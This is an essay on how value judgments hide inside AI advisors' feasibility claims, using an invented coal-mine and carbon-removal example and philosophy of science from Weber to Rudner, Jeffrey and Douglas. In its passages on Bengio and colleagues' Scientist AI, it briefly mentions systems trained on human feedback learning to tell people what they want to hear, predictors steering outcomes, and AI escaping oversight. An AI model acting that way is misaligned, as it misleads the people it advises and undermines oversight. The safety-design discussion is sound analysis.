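# Hidden value judgments in AI advisors' claims about what is feasible

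## What a feasibility claim is, and why advisors are asked to keep to the facts

A feasibility claim is a statement that people can or cannot carry out some option. Engineers make such claims about bridges, treasuries about budgets, and climate researchers about emission targets. Suppose a minister asks an AI system whether the country should pay for carbon dioxide removal (CDR), which means taking CO2 out of the air, for example by burning crops for energy and burying the resulting CO2. The reply includes this claim: "Holding warming below 2 °C without large-scale carbon removal is not feasible."

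The minister could take that sentence as a claim about physics. Warming depends mainly on the total CO2 that people have emitted, so a temperature limit implies a fixed carbon budget, and once the world has exceeded it, only removing CO2 can bring the total back down. The minister could also take it as a claim about engineering (nobody can build clean power stations fast enough), cost (the world could do it, but at a price the speaker thinks is too high), or politics (voters would throw out any government that tried). These readings call for very different responses, because a minister can't change the physics but can raise budgets and persuade voters.

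The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, addressed this ambiguity in *Assessing Transformation Pathways* (2014). Some goals are out of reach. For example, if countries delay further emission cuts for long enough and have no means of carbon removal, it can become physically impossible to bring greenhouse gases to 450 parts per million of CO2-equivalent by 2100, a concentration that researchers often pair with the 2 °C limit. In many other cases, the IPCC wrote, statements about feasibility are "bound up in subjective assessments" of how a pathway's cost, speed or social acceptance might affect the "ability or desire" of societies to follow it. Including desire means that a pathway people could follow but would rather not is called infeasible, just like one that nobody could follow.

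Researchers have since tried to separate the different meanings of "feasible". *Assessing feasibility concerns in climate mitigation scenarios*, from the European Institute on Economics and the Environment (EIEE), describes a framework by EIEE and IIASA, a research institute in Austria. The framework rates a mitigation pathway decade by decade on geophysical, technological, economic, institutional and socio-cultural grounds. A minister told only that a pathway is "not feasible" cannot tell which of these five grounds is the problem.

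An AI advisor is an AI system that people consult about a decision they will make themselves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do much of an advisor's work. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) advise policymakers on using them to collect, interpret and synthesise information and to draft policy. They disclose that a model helped to collect and synthesise the sources for their own guidance. They also assume that none of these steps is neutral. This matters for feasibility claims because they typically arise in the middle of the process, when a person or an AI system summarises many studies in one sentence.

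A value judgment is a judgment about what is good, fair, acceptable or worth its drawbacks. "The closures would put 60,000 people out of work" is a factual statement, whether or not it is true, while "that is too many" is a value judgment. The boundary is less obvious when a statement is about other people's values. "Most voters would reject the closures" is a forecast, and polling can support or undermine it without anyone deciding whether the voters are right. So even the political reading of the sample claim could be purely factual, as long as it covers only what voters would do and not the advisor's view of what they should put up with.

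### The same value in two places

Advice about options usually has two steps. The first applies constraints, which are conditions an option must meet to be considered at all. The options that meet every constraint make up the feasible set. The second step ranks the options in that set by a measure called the objective. Analysts can put the same value into either step, and their choice greatly affects what the minister sees.

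Suppose an invented country has three plans, each of which would do its share towards the 2 °C limit. The Gradual plan closes coal mines slowly and relies on carbon removal later. The Rapid plan closes them within ten years and needs no large-scale removal. The Cushioned plan closes them even more slowly than the Gradual plan, supports miners generously, and relies on even more removal. The value at stake is sparing workers from sudden job loss.

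If the analyst puts that value into the objective, each lost job counts as a cost in addition to the money. The table's last three columns give the total, in billions of euros, at three prices per job.

| Plan | Large-scale removal? | Cost (€ billion) | Sudden job losses | Total at €200,000 per job | Total at €1 million per job | Total at €4 million per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Yes | 60 | 20,000 | 64 | 80 | 140 |
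| Rapid | No | 40 | 60,000 | 52 | 100 | 280 |
| Cushioned | Yes | 90 | 10,000 | 92 | 100 | 130 |

Which plan is cheapest depends on the price the analyst puts on each job. Rapid is cheapest below €500,000 per job, Gradual between €500,000 and €3 million, and Cushioned above that. A minister who dislikes the ranking can ask what price the analyst used and try another.

Suppose instead that the analyst leaves jobs out of the objective and imposes a constraint that no plan may cause more than 50,000 sudden job losses. This rules out Rapid before the plans are ranked. Gradual is the cheaper of the two feasible plans that remain, Gradual and Cushioned, and an AI advisor working from this analysis could report that the country cannot meet its target without large-scale carbon removal. That report is correct given the constraint. But the minister never learns that Rapid would have saved €20 billion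 compared with Gradual and caused 40,000 more sudden job losses, which works out to €500,000 for each job spared. The minister might well have paid that to protect the miners, but the analyst already made that decision by imposing the constraint.

Constraints can still be legitimate. Some are facts, such as how much land a country has. Others express values that people do not want traded off. For example, few governments would want forced labour listed as an option with a price. But deciding that a value should not be traded off is itself a value judgment, and often a weightier one than choosing a price.

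### What a climate-economy model can show

Much of the evidence about pathways to 2 °C comes from integrated assessment models (IAMs), computer models that combine the economy, energy, land and climate. They use assumptions about population, economic growth, resources, technology and policy to compute emissions, energy use, land use and costs, usually up to 2100. Researchers can set such a model either to maximise expected net benefits over time or to meet a target such as 2 °C (*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, 2026). The IAMs that currently inform the IPCC's work on cutting emissions compute the cheapest pathway to a given target (Nappo, 2026, *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*). The target typically enters the model as a constraint in the form of a carbon budget. Further constraints can represent limits on resources,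 available technology, labour and finance, according to *What are IAMs?* by the IAMC, the modellers' own consortium. "No solution found" means that the model could not compute a pathway that meets all its constraints. Sometimes the cause is physical, because the pathway has exceeded the carbon budget and the model includes no way of removing CO2. Often, according to the IPCC, the cause is instead that modellers have pushed the model beyond the range it was designed for, with energy systems changing faster than it can represent or carbon prices too high for its computational structure. In such cases, another model, or a later version of the same one, may produce a pathway.

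The sample claim could easily have come from a run of this kind. A modeller imposes a 2 °C budget, switches off carbon removal and gets no solution. The modeller has learned that this model, with these settings, cannot reach the target without removal. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018), an explainer based on interviews with modellers, warns against reading any more into such a result. Céline Guivarch, a climate economist in Paris, told Carbon Brief that a trajectory that works in a model can also prove "quite unfeasible in the real world". Most of these models barely account for politics, so a successful run gives little indication of whether any parliament would vote for the result.

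Choosing the settings also requires judgment. Nappo describes the tuning of upper limits on new technologies as particularly challenging because there are no long historical records of how fast the world can replace its energy system. A limit on the speed of change may reflect how fast factories can expand, but it may also reflect a guess about how much upheaval people will tolerate, and the number in the model doesn't show which. Hollnaicher (2025), in *Assessing Feasibility with Value-laden Models*, examines the value assumptions inside IAMs at book length and argues for a "thick" conception of feasibility, one that explicitly includes moral considerations. This approach is defensible, but it requires modellers to take on ethical questions that a long tradition says they should not handle at all.

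### The case for keeping advisors to the facts

The German sociologist Max Weber gave that tradition its classic form. Gerhard Schurz (2024) recounts in *Hypothetical value judgements* that between 1913 and 1917 Weber argued against a group of professors who thought social scientists should proclaim value judgments from the lectern with the authority of science. Weber replied that neither logic nor observation can justify a value judgment, which grows out of a person's interests and view of the world. A scholar who wants to be objective should therefore describe the facts and keep them clearly apart from personal values. In his lecture *Science as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) applied this argument to teaching. He claimed that when scholars bring in their own value judgments, "a full understanding of the facts ceases", and that a useful teacher's first task is to make students face facts that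 are inconvenient for their own party.

Weber's rule allows practical advice. University of Notre Dame's *Science as a Vocation*, a commentary on the lecture, summarises the rule as allowing science to show that doing X results in Y, or that anyone who wants B will need A. The minister sets the goal, and the advisor explains the means and the consequences. Weber also noticed that tone matters. Listeners can discount an openly passionate lecturer, but they get confused when facts and exhortation come in the same dispassionate voice, which is roughly how most chatbots write.

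Schurz, who defends a modern version of Weber's position, reasons that if M is a necessary means to an end E, then whoever accepts E, side effects included, has reason to accept M. The expert vouches only for the link between means and end. The sample claim carries so much force because it amounts to saying that carbon removal is a necessary means to the 2 °C goal, which seems to leave a minister committed to that goal no choice. But Schurz distinguishes necessary means from optimal ones. Letting in fresh air requires opening the room to the outside in some way. Opening a window is only the best way to do it, and calling it "best" already involves evaluating costs and side effects. In the invented country, carbon removal was at most the best means, but the cap on job losses made it look necessary.

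Democratic control is the most direct reason for the division of labour. Voters can dismiss a minister who misjudges how much a miner's job matters, but not a modeller, still less a language model that may be answering similar questions in several ministries at once. Advice in the form "if you want this, you need that" lets its users check whether they share the assumed goal, and Schurz counts this as a service to democracy.

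Keeping to the facts also helps protect trust, because people who follow an expert's unconditional recommendation and later find that it served somebody else's priorities will probably doubt the expert's facts as well. Schurz complains that experts often neglected to mention the side effects of the measures they recommended during the Covid-19 pandemic. The IPCC protects its own standing by committing to "policy-neutral" assessment. Nappo reports that its working group on emission cuts accepts scenarios from research teams around the world after only minimal vetting, so that its authors don't have to choose whose pathways deserve attention. As a result, in Nappo's view, the collection lacks variety and serves some policymakers better than others.

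Another reason for advisors to keep to the facts is specialisation. Ministers need specialists to run integrated assessment models (IAMs), but those specialists have no special training in judging how much unemployment a cleaner climate is worth. In *Separating facts from values*, Koomey draws on a career in energy research and sets the same limit on analysis as Weber did. Analysis can lay out the consequences so that others can choose, but an analyst who makes the choice has also made a value judgment.

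The economist Robin Hanson would build the division between values and facts into the constitution. In *Futarchy*, he proposes that we "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which might combine national income with health, leisure and the environment, and betting markets would forecast which policies would raise it. Suppose someone proposes a law to fund carbon removal. Traders bet on future welfare if the law passes, and separately on future welfare if it does not. Once the decision is made, the bets on the option not chosen are cancelled. If the market prices clearly show higher expected welfare with the law than without it, the proposal becomes law. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Hanson described democracy as a system for combining values and information, and said that only the information part needs replacing.

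Futarchy suits the problem of hidden constraints fairly well. Elected representatives write all the official values into the objective, and no analyst rejects a plan as unacceptable; a ruinous plan would get a poor forecast instead. Somebody must still decide which proposals reach the market. There is also less evidence for futarchy than the climate case would need. Hanson points to racetrack odds, orange juice futures and forecasts of Hewlett Packard printer sales, where markets did better than experts or official forecasts. But those bets pay out soon, while traders betting on welfare in 2100 will not live to lose money on a wrong forecast.

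Tyler Cowen, an economist and a friendly critic, raised a more basic doubt in Marginal Revolution's *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007): "I don't think values and beliefs can be so easily separated." Hanson replied the same day on the blog Overcoming Bias, denying any disagreement: "I never said fact-value separation was easy." If the separation is only difficult, better models and more careful advisors could achieve it. But some philosophers think the two can't be fully separated, because even deciding that the evidence for a claim is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to get the claim wrong.

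## Can an AI report the facts and leave the values to people?

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) ("qua" means "acting as") makes the best-known argument against a clean separation of facts and values. Rudner was attacking the value-free ideal, the view that social and moral values should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a scientific claim. He wanted to find a value judgment that even a perfect scientist could not avoid. Earlier critics had pointed out that choosing a research topic is a value judgment, and that scientists have biases like everyone else. Rudner thought these criticisms were too weak, because defenders of the ideal could reply that people choose a topic before the research begins, and that good scientists try to keep their biases out of their research.

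Rudner found a value judgment in the step where a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question. In Rudner's examples, we should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, but we can be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had consciously asked how sure they needed to be.

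The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this problem inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. How much evidence to demand depends partly on how bad each mistake would be.

### How sure an advisor needs to be

Decision theory makes Rudner's point precise. Suppose an advisor has to call a plan either "feasible" or "not feasible", and the evidence gives a probability p that people could carry it out. Let A be the cost of wrongly accepting the plan as feasible, and R the cost of wrongly rejecting it. An advisor who says "feasible" will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of that answer is (1 − p) × A. The expected cost of saying "not feasible" is p × R. Saying "feasible" is at least as good when

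(1 − p) × A ≤ p × R, which rearranges to p ≥ A / (A + R).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the probability has to exceed, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Suppose the evidence gives a 70 per cent chance that the invented country could carry out the Rapid plan, which closes the coal mines within ten years. Wrongly accepting the plan would put the climate target at risk, because the closures would stall. Wrongly rejecting it would mean paying for a more expensive plan when the cheaper one would have worked.

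| A : R | Bar | Verdict at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | Feasible |
| 2 : 1 | 0.67 | Feasible |
| 4 : 1 | 0.80 | Not feasible |
| 19 : 1 | 0.95 | Not feasible |

The verdict changes when A reaches seven thirds of R. So two advisors can agree on every fact about the mines and power stations and still give the minister opposite answers, because one of them minds a failed plan more. The advisors may not notice that they have made a value judgment. Someone who never calls a plan "feasible" below a 95 per cent chance of success may feel merely careful, but is acting as if wrongly accepting a plan were nineteen times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Using a conventional threshold doesn't remove the problem. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the customary significance levels, such as 5 per cent.

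### Jeffrey's way out

Three years later, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, adopted most of this reasoning but drew a different conclusion. If scientists can't accept hypotheses without making value judgments, he argued, they should stop accepting them and instead say how probable each one is on the current evidence. The people who have to act can then combine that probability with their own view of the stakes.

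Jeffrey's main reason was that people may rely on a single hypothesis for many decisions, so nobody can set one correct level of confidence for accepting it. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, so a level high enough for the child is too high for the monkey, and nobody can tell from the hypothesis which of them will rely on it. The difficulty is worse for an AI system, which may answer the same question for thousands of people without knowing what is at stake for them.

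Two ministries in the invented country could differ in the same way as the doctor and the vet. The energy ministry can change course fairly cheaply if the closures stall, so it regards the two mistakes as equally bad and would accept the plan if its chance of success were above 50 per cent. The finance ministry would have borrowed against the plan, so it regards wrong acceptance as four times as bad as wrong rejection and would require a chance above 80 per cent. A verdict of "not feasible" would suit the finance ministry but mislead the energy ministry. If the AI instead reported a 70 per cent chance of success, the energy ministry could accept the plan and the finance ministry could reject it, each according to its own stakes.

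The acceptance rule also gives the expected loss from a misleading verdict. Someone who acts on the wrong side of their own bar loses, on average, (A + R) times the distance between p and the bar. If A and R are both €10 billion for the energy ministry and p is 0.2 above its bar, following a "not feasible" verdict based on the finance ministry's bar costs it an expected €4 billion (€20 billion × 0.2).

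Jeffrey admitted that his alternative was unfinished. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and he didn't think one existed. Even with such a theory, it would be hard to use. It also looks very little like science as people know it, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal in 1953 and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7. If accepting hypotheses takes value judgments, so does reporting a probability. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

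Deciding how sure to be about the 0.7 is a real problem, but a smaller one than Rudner's original. Suppose the evidence supports 0.65 and the advisor reports 0.7. Only readers whose bar lies between those two numbers will decide differently. If such a reader has the same €20 billion in total at stake, the expected loss is at most €1 billion, compared with €4 billion for the misleading verdict. Reporting a probability still has consequences, as Rudner thought, but the advisor's values can do less harm this way than through a verdict, provided that the number is roughly right.

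### Choices made before there is a number

Later critics have concentrated on that proviso. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas recounts how philosophers had tried to protect science by distinguishing discovery from justification. On this view, values could influence how scientists came up with ideas, but only reason and evidence could justify them. Douglas's own work shows that scientists make many choices on the way to a justified result.

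Douglas's best-known case concerns dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Gregor Betz (2013) uses it in *In defence of the value free ideal* to set out her argument before answering it. Scientists studying whether dioxins cause cancer have to choose a level of statistical significance, a reading of ambiguous data, and a model of how the harm depends on the dose. In one model small doses are harmless, while in the other the harm shrinks in proportion to the dose but never disappears. The evidence doesn't settle these choices, and each affects the result. If the scientists overstate the danger, regulators will shut down useful industries, and if they understate it, the public will go on being exposed to a poison. The scientists have therefore taken inductive risks at several points before they have a probability to report.

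Betz distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from cases like this. Rudner concludes that value-free science is impossible. Betz finds that doubtful even if the evidence leaves some choices open, because a scientist could settle them by rolling a die, which doesn't seem to express any moral value. Douglas concludes that value-free science would be irresponsible, because scientists can foresee that errors will hurt people, and anyone who makes a choice with foreseeable victims ought to consider them. Betz thinks this argument is stronger, and that seems right, since a scientist who set the safety limit for dioxins by rolling a die would be ignoring the people whom an error could harm.

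Betz answers that scientists often don't have to make the choice. They can run both dose models, try several significance levels, and report the range of results. They can say that something is possible or unlikely, or that it follows if one grants a certain assumption. Douglas replies, in a passage Betz quotes, that even a statement of uncertainty may be wrong, and that to treat this further uncertainty as unimportant "is always a moral judgment". This is Rudner's objection to Jeffrey, applied one level up. Betz thinks the objection eventually fails, because scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, when the chance of error is so small that people with very different values would all accept it.

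This defence works for both ministries if the advisor isn't confident of exactly 0.7 but is almost certain that the right figure lies between 0.6 and 0.75. The energy ministry's bar of 0.5 is below that range, and the finance ministry's bar of 0.8 is above it. But if the advisor can only be that certain of a range from 0.3 to 0.9, both bars fall inside it, and neither ministry learns whether its bar is met. Narrowing the range would help them but increase the chance of error, and deciding whether to do so is a judgment about inductive risk. Betz's strategy therefore works best where the evidence is good or the decision isn't close.

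Katie Steele raises a different difficulty in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012). She agrees with the critics that Rudner's argument fails as it stands, and rebuilds it around the form in which advisors have to communicate their results. An advisor's beliefs may not fit the form a client requires. The IPCC, for example, asks its authors to use set phrases. It has one scale for likelihood and another for confidence, so they can express high confidence that some quantity is likely to lie in a given range (Dethier 2023). "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. An author who thinks the probability is around 60 to 70 per cent has to choose between "likely" and something weaker, and can reasonably consider what readers will do with each phrase.

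Steele also revives Rudner's objection to Jeffrey by distinguishing private from public decisions. On one reading, a scientist can be 70 per cent sure of something without having decided anything, but she makes a decision when she tells a government so.

Betz had offered the IPCC as a model of value-free advice. In response, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel still needs to "translate" its claims in this way. The dispute continues. Sikorski, who defends the value-free ideal, acknowledges that most writers of the past thirty years have regarded it as obsolete, but lists several who have recently viewed it more favourably.

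### An AI designed to report probabilities

An AI system might do what Jeffrey had in mind better than a human scientist. It could assign a probability to every statement it is asked about without caring what happens next. The fullest design along these lines is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Several of them work at LawZero, the AI safety organisation Bengio founded. They worry mainly that systems trained to achieve results will pick up unintended goals, so they propose a system that only predicts. The paper gives the mathematics and requirements for such a system and leaves building one to later work.

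Its central part is the Predictor, which takes a statement that is either true or false and returns a probability. That probability should be the Bayesian posterior. To calculate it, one starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis before any data come in, and then updates it on a fixed set of data. Hypotheses that explain the data well gain probability, and the others lose it. The target is P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>), which has no term for how bad a mistake would be. Here P<sub>0</sub> is the prior, D<sub>n</sub> is the data, y is the statement, and x is whatever the user wants to take as given.

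Most of what people write is not established fact, so Bengio and colleagues divide all the data into two kinds. They record direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements as facts. They record everything else as a "communication act", meaning that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, they record only that the society claimed it. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the other data.

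The design handles values the same way. "Red is the best color" is phrased as a factual claim but expresses a preference, so the system stores it as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color'". It can do the same with "torture is wrong". People who disagree about whether moral claims can be true can still agree that somebody made one. The Predictor can therefore learn a great deal about what people value without endorsing any of it, as a pollster can. Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor is not guaranteed to arrive at moral truth.

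The training matters as much as the data. Developers usually train chatbots partly on human feedback, which rewards answers that evaluators like and can teach a system to tell people what they want to hear. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of giving an answer, and developers may not choose between versions of the Predictor on that basis either. Training may still penalise the Predictor for departing from the posterior, and the Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

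They state this requirement mathematically. A training process is "consequence-invariant" if it treats predictors the same way before and after any shuffle of the possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. It therefore can't favour one future over an equally probable one merely because somebody would prefer it. They prove that the Bayesian posterior has this property. One of their examples is a number that drifts up or down at random, where each published forecast nudges the next step. A consequence-invariant predictor can't push the number towards +10 from every starting point, because it would have to push equally hard towards −10. They acknowledge that it could still pull the number towards zero, because swapping positive and negative leaves zero unchanged.

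If the Predictor worked as designed, it would give Jeffrey most of what he wanted. No wish to close the coal mines or keep them open would influence its estimate for the Rapid plan, and the two ministries could apply their own thresholds to the result. It would also weaken Rudner's objection, since the number would follow from the prior, the data and the training, without anybody weighing the consequences of reporting 0.7. These benefits depend on training bringing the Predictor's estimates close to the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues support with assumptions and informal arguments as well as proofs. Their theorem that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor also assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit the data equally well, and that training doesn't make them much more common.

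### Where values could come back in

When a minister asks this system whether the Rapid plan is feasible, the first difficulty is the word "feasible". The Predictor handles only statements that are definitely true or false, such as "The country closes its last coal mine within ten years of passing the law". "The Rapid plan is feasible" might be such a statement, or it might be a preference phrased as a fact, like "Red is the best color". Whoever designs the data preparation has to decide how to treat it.

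Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel", thick concepts. Betz lists Hilary Putnam among those who argue from thick concepts that factual and normative statements cannot be separated. "Feasible" often works like a thick concept, since it can mean that people could do something or that they could do it without giving up too much.

Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to avoid confidently ruling out what the user meant, and to express any doubt about the meaning as uncertainty in its answer. This is sensible for safety warnings, but it could mislead here. Suppose the Predictor gives equal weight to two readings of "feasible". One is that the country can finish the closures in ten years, which has a probability of 0.7. The other is that it can do so with no more than 50,000 sudden job losses, which has a probability close to zero. Averaging the two gives about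 0.35. The minister would probably take this for doubt about whether the closures can work, when about half of the doubt comes from an unanswered question about how many lost jobs are too many.

Rewording the question solves that problem, but the answer still depends on the prior. Suppose the evidence is 7/3 times as probable if the country can carry out the Rapid plan as if it can't. Someone who thought the chance was 50 per cent should now put it at 70 per cent. Someone who started at 30 per cent should end at 50, and someone who started at 80 per cent should end at just over 90. All three have used the same evidence correctly, but the last estimate meets even the finance ministry's threshold.

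Bengio and colleagues intend the prior to be broad and neutral, and suggest one that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. But the length of a description depends partly on the language it is written in. Jeffrey had noticed a similar problem in the work of Rudolf Carnap, who tried to determine by logic alone how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap's system still required someone to choose a measure of support, and he called that choice a practical decision. Large amounts of data can make the choice of prior almost irrelevant, but there is little historical data on rapid changes to a whole energy system.

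The data can also be lopsided, even if they are informative and nobody has selected them to steer the answers, as the design assumes. If most modelling teams impose similar limits on how fast clean technology can spread, a large collection of their results will contain many runs that fail without large-scale carbon removal. The Predictor would accurately record each failure as the output of a computation. It would then have to work out how much the failures reflect the world and how much they reflect the modellers' settings, which it could do only if the data contained enough evidence about the settings.

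Even so, not every choice of prior or dataset is a moral one. An engineer who picks a prior because it is simple isn't thinking about miners, and Betz's point about the die applies here. But Douglas's point also applies if the engineer knows that another equally reasonable prior would reverse the advice. Choosing between them without considering the consequences is then hard to defend.

Developers must also choose how much weight to give different questions in training. Because computing power is limited, real training would stop before the Predictor matched the posterior perfectly, and this choice affects where the remaining errors fall. Bengio and colleagues require developers to devote a meaningful share of training to questions about whichever harm the system is supposed to prevent. This doesn't bias the answers in any direction, but it means that a judgment about what matters affects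 which answers are most accurate.

Some forecasts help bring about what they predict. For example, manufacturers might build new wind-turbine factories only if they expect the mine closures to go ahead. If an AI advisor that everyone trusts puts the plan's chances at 90 per cent, they build the factories and the forecast is correct. If it says 20 per cent, they don't build them, and that forecast is correct too. The advisor can't choose between the two on the evidence, because either would come true. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the "scaffold", the software around the Predictor, and require it to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. One criterion they suggest, preferring the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm, is reasonable, but it is plainly a value judgment.

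The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which can withhold an answer. Developers specify a harmful event, and the Predictor estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of that event compared with staying silent. If the increase reaches a threshold, the user gets no answer. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds, a scale on which going from 1 to 2 per cent and going from 50 to 67 per cent are both steps of about 0.7. Suppose the specified event is serious unrest in the mining regions, and releasing a forecast about the Rapid plan would raise the probability of unrest from 1 to 2 per cent. The minister would get the forecast if the threshold were 1, but not if it were 0.5.

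Bengio and colleagues openly call the definition of harm a normative decision that people should make, and say the same of the overall level of risk that the system may add. They mainly have in mind harms such as an AI escaping human oversight, which would seldom be a reason to withhold an answer about coal mines. But they also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and note that cases where silence carries risks need separate analysis. Policy advice is often such a case, because a minister who gets no answer still has to act. A missing forecast can do as much harm as a wrong one, so the people who set the threshold have to compare two kinds of mistake, as Rudner's scientist did.

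The same happens if users ask for words instead of numbers. Bengio and colleagues describe using the Predictor as a classifier that answers "True" when the probability is close enough to 1, "False" when close enough to 0, and "Unknown" in between. Whoever decides what counts as close enough is making the value judgment Rudner described, about how strong the evidence must be to accept a claim.

### Different things that arrive together

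Putnam rejected the fact/value dichotomy, but complained that people often misheard him as saying there is no real difference between facts and values. Eric Winsberg (2024) starts from this complaint in *Managing Values in Science*, and uses decision theory to distinguish values from probabilities. A probability measures how strongly someone expects an outcome, and a value measures how much they prefer it to others. But he considers it practically impossible for scientists to separate the two so that they are "packaged for transfer".

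In his example, someone who wants to cross a road as a truck approaches asks an expert on trucks whether it is safe. A yes-or-no answer depends on when the truck will arrive and on how bad it would be to get hit compared with not getting across. Telling the expert to "err on the side of safety" doesn't help much without saying by how much. The expert can explain that she used one brand of speed detector because it gives more cautious readings, but a layperson can't tell from this whether she was cautious enough. She may not know herself how much of her answer came from her estimate of the truck's speed and how much from her fear of an accident.

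Winsberg gives the real case of a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa, which estimated that a certain minimum price would lead to 20,585 fewer deaths over twenty years. The modellers had divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. Ten groups would have shown whether the policy shifted money from the poorest tenth of the population to the next poorest. Someone who thinks it terrible to make the very poorest poorer would want to know that, while someone who cares mainly about the lives saved might see it as a distraction from a good policy. So even the number of groups can depend on how the modellers weigh one value against another, and the model contains many other choices like it. In the invented country, a single price per lost job was enough to express the value at stake, but only because the example has three plans and two quantities.

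Winsberg makes a strong case that no one can list all the values in a model and hand the list to a minister. It is less clear how much his argument shows about the Predictor. He argues partly that human experts can't look into their own minds and separate what they expect from what they fear. The kind of machine Bengio and colleagues describe would have no such fears, and its developers could retrain it with a different prior to see what changed. But the developers would still choose the prior, the data and the vocabulary, and Winsberg's argument applies to them.

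His definition of values also makes his conclusion easier to reach. For Winsberg, a person's values are the preferences we have to attribute to them to make sense of their choices as rational. Every choice then involves values, even following a convention out of habit, since one could always have broken with it. That may be true, but it doesn't help the minister work out which choices are worth worrying about. Under the acceptance rule, a hidden choice matters to a particular decision when another defensible choice would have moved the probability across the decision-maker's threshold. If modelling five wealth groups leads to the same decision as modelling ten, the minister can leave the number to the modellers. This test requires somebody to try the alternatives, and it won't detect a choice that kept some outcome out of the model altogether.

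Rudner was right about verdicts. An advisor who says only "feasible" or "not feasible" has decided for the user how much evidence is enough, which is harmless only when the evidence is so one-sided that every reasonable standard gives the same answer. Jeffrey and Betz showed that advisors can usually avoid verdicts, and that giving a probability or an honest range leaves most of the decision to the people who will live with it. Bengio and colleagues have described a machine that, if it can be built, could supply such probabilities without any stake in the result. Douglas, Steele and Winsberg have shown that the numbers will still depend on earlier choices, some of which evidence cannot settle. The sample claim about carbon removal gives the minister neither a probability nor a range, and it leaves "feasible" undefined.

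## Restate the claim in full and examine its cut-offs

A minister who receives the sample claim can ask the AI advisor to restate it in full: "Actor A cannot do X by time T, at a cost below C, with probability above P, holding Y fixed." A is whoever would have to act. P is how likely success must be before the advisor will call the option feasible. Y is everything the advisor assumes will stay the same, from the laws of physics to next year's budget.

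"Holding warming below 2 °C without large-scale carbon removal is not feasible" could be short for either of these:

- All governments together cannot keep warming below 2 °C until 2100 with less than a billion tonnes of carbon removal a year, at any cost, with a probability above two thirds, if global emissions do not start to fall before 2040.
- All governments together cannot keep warming below 2 °C until 2100 with less than a billion tonnes of carbon removal a year, while losing less than 5 per cent of GDP, with a probability above two thirds, if diets and energy use follow present trends.

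If the advisor meant the first sentence, the lesson is that governments shouldn't wait until 2040. Under the second, they might still succeed if they gave up 6 per cent of GDP or if people used less energy. Even "large-scale" contains a cut-off, because somebody has to decide that a billion tonnes a year is large.

The minister can then change one entry at a time and check whether the verdict changes. Entries that make no difference need no further attention. An AI system may make up plausible entries after the fact, so the minister should ask which study each one comes from. If the advisor can't say what cost or probability it based "not feasible" on, the claim is incomplete, and the minister has no reason yet to drop the option.

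### The chance of success if someone tried

The entry for probability needs care, because the chance that people will do something can differ greatly from the chance that they would succeed if they tried. Southwood's survey of the philosophical debate, *The feasibility issue*, uses the example of Australia invading Tuvalu, a tiny Pacific island state. Australia almost certainly won't, but it easily could. Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood therefore proposed that an outcome is feasible for someone who would be reasonably likely to bring it about if they tried.

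Suppose the Rapid plan for closing the coal mines has a 70 per cent chance of success if the government tries it, but the government is only 10 per cent likely to try it. If the mines won't close on time without the plan, the overall chance that they close on time is 7 per cent. An AI advisor that calls the plan "not feasible" because of the 7 per cent is mostly telling the minister what the minister will probably decide.

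Brennan and Southwood's proposal faces an objection about people who cannot bring themselves to try. Southwood imagines that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he can't try to rescue a drowning person from water with harmless jellyfish in it. He would succeed if he tried, so the proposal implies that the rescue is feasible for him. Many people think this is wrong, though some philosophers accept it. A coalition government that would collapse before it could propose closing the mines may be in a similar position. People will disagree about whether such a government can't act or won't, so an advisor should report the risk of collapse separately.

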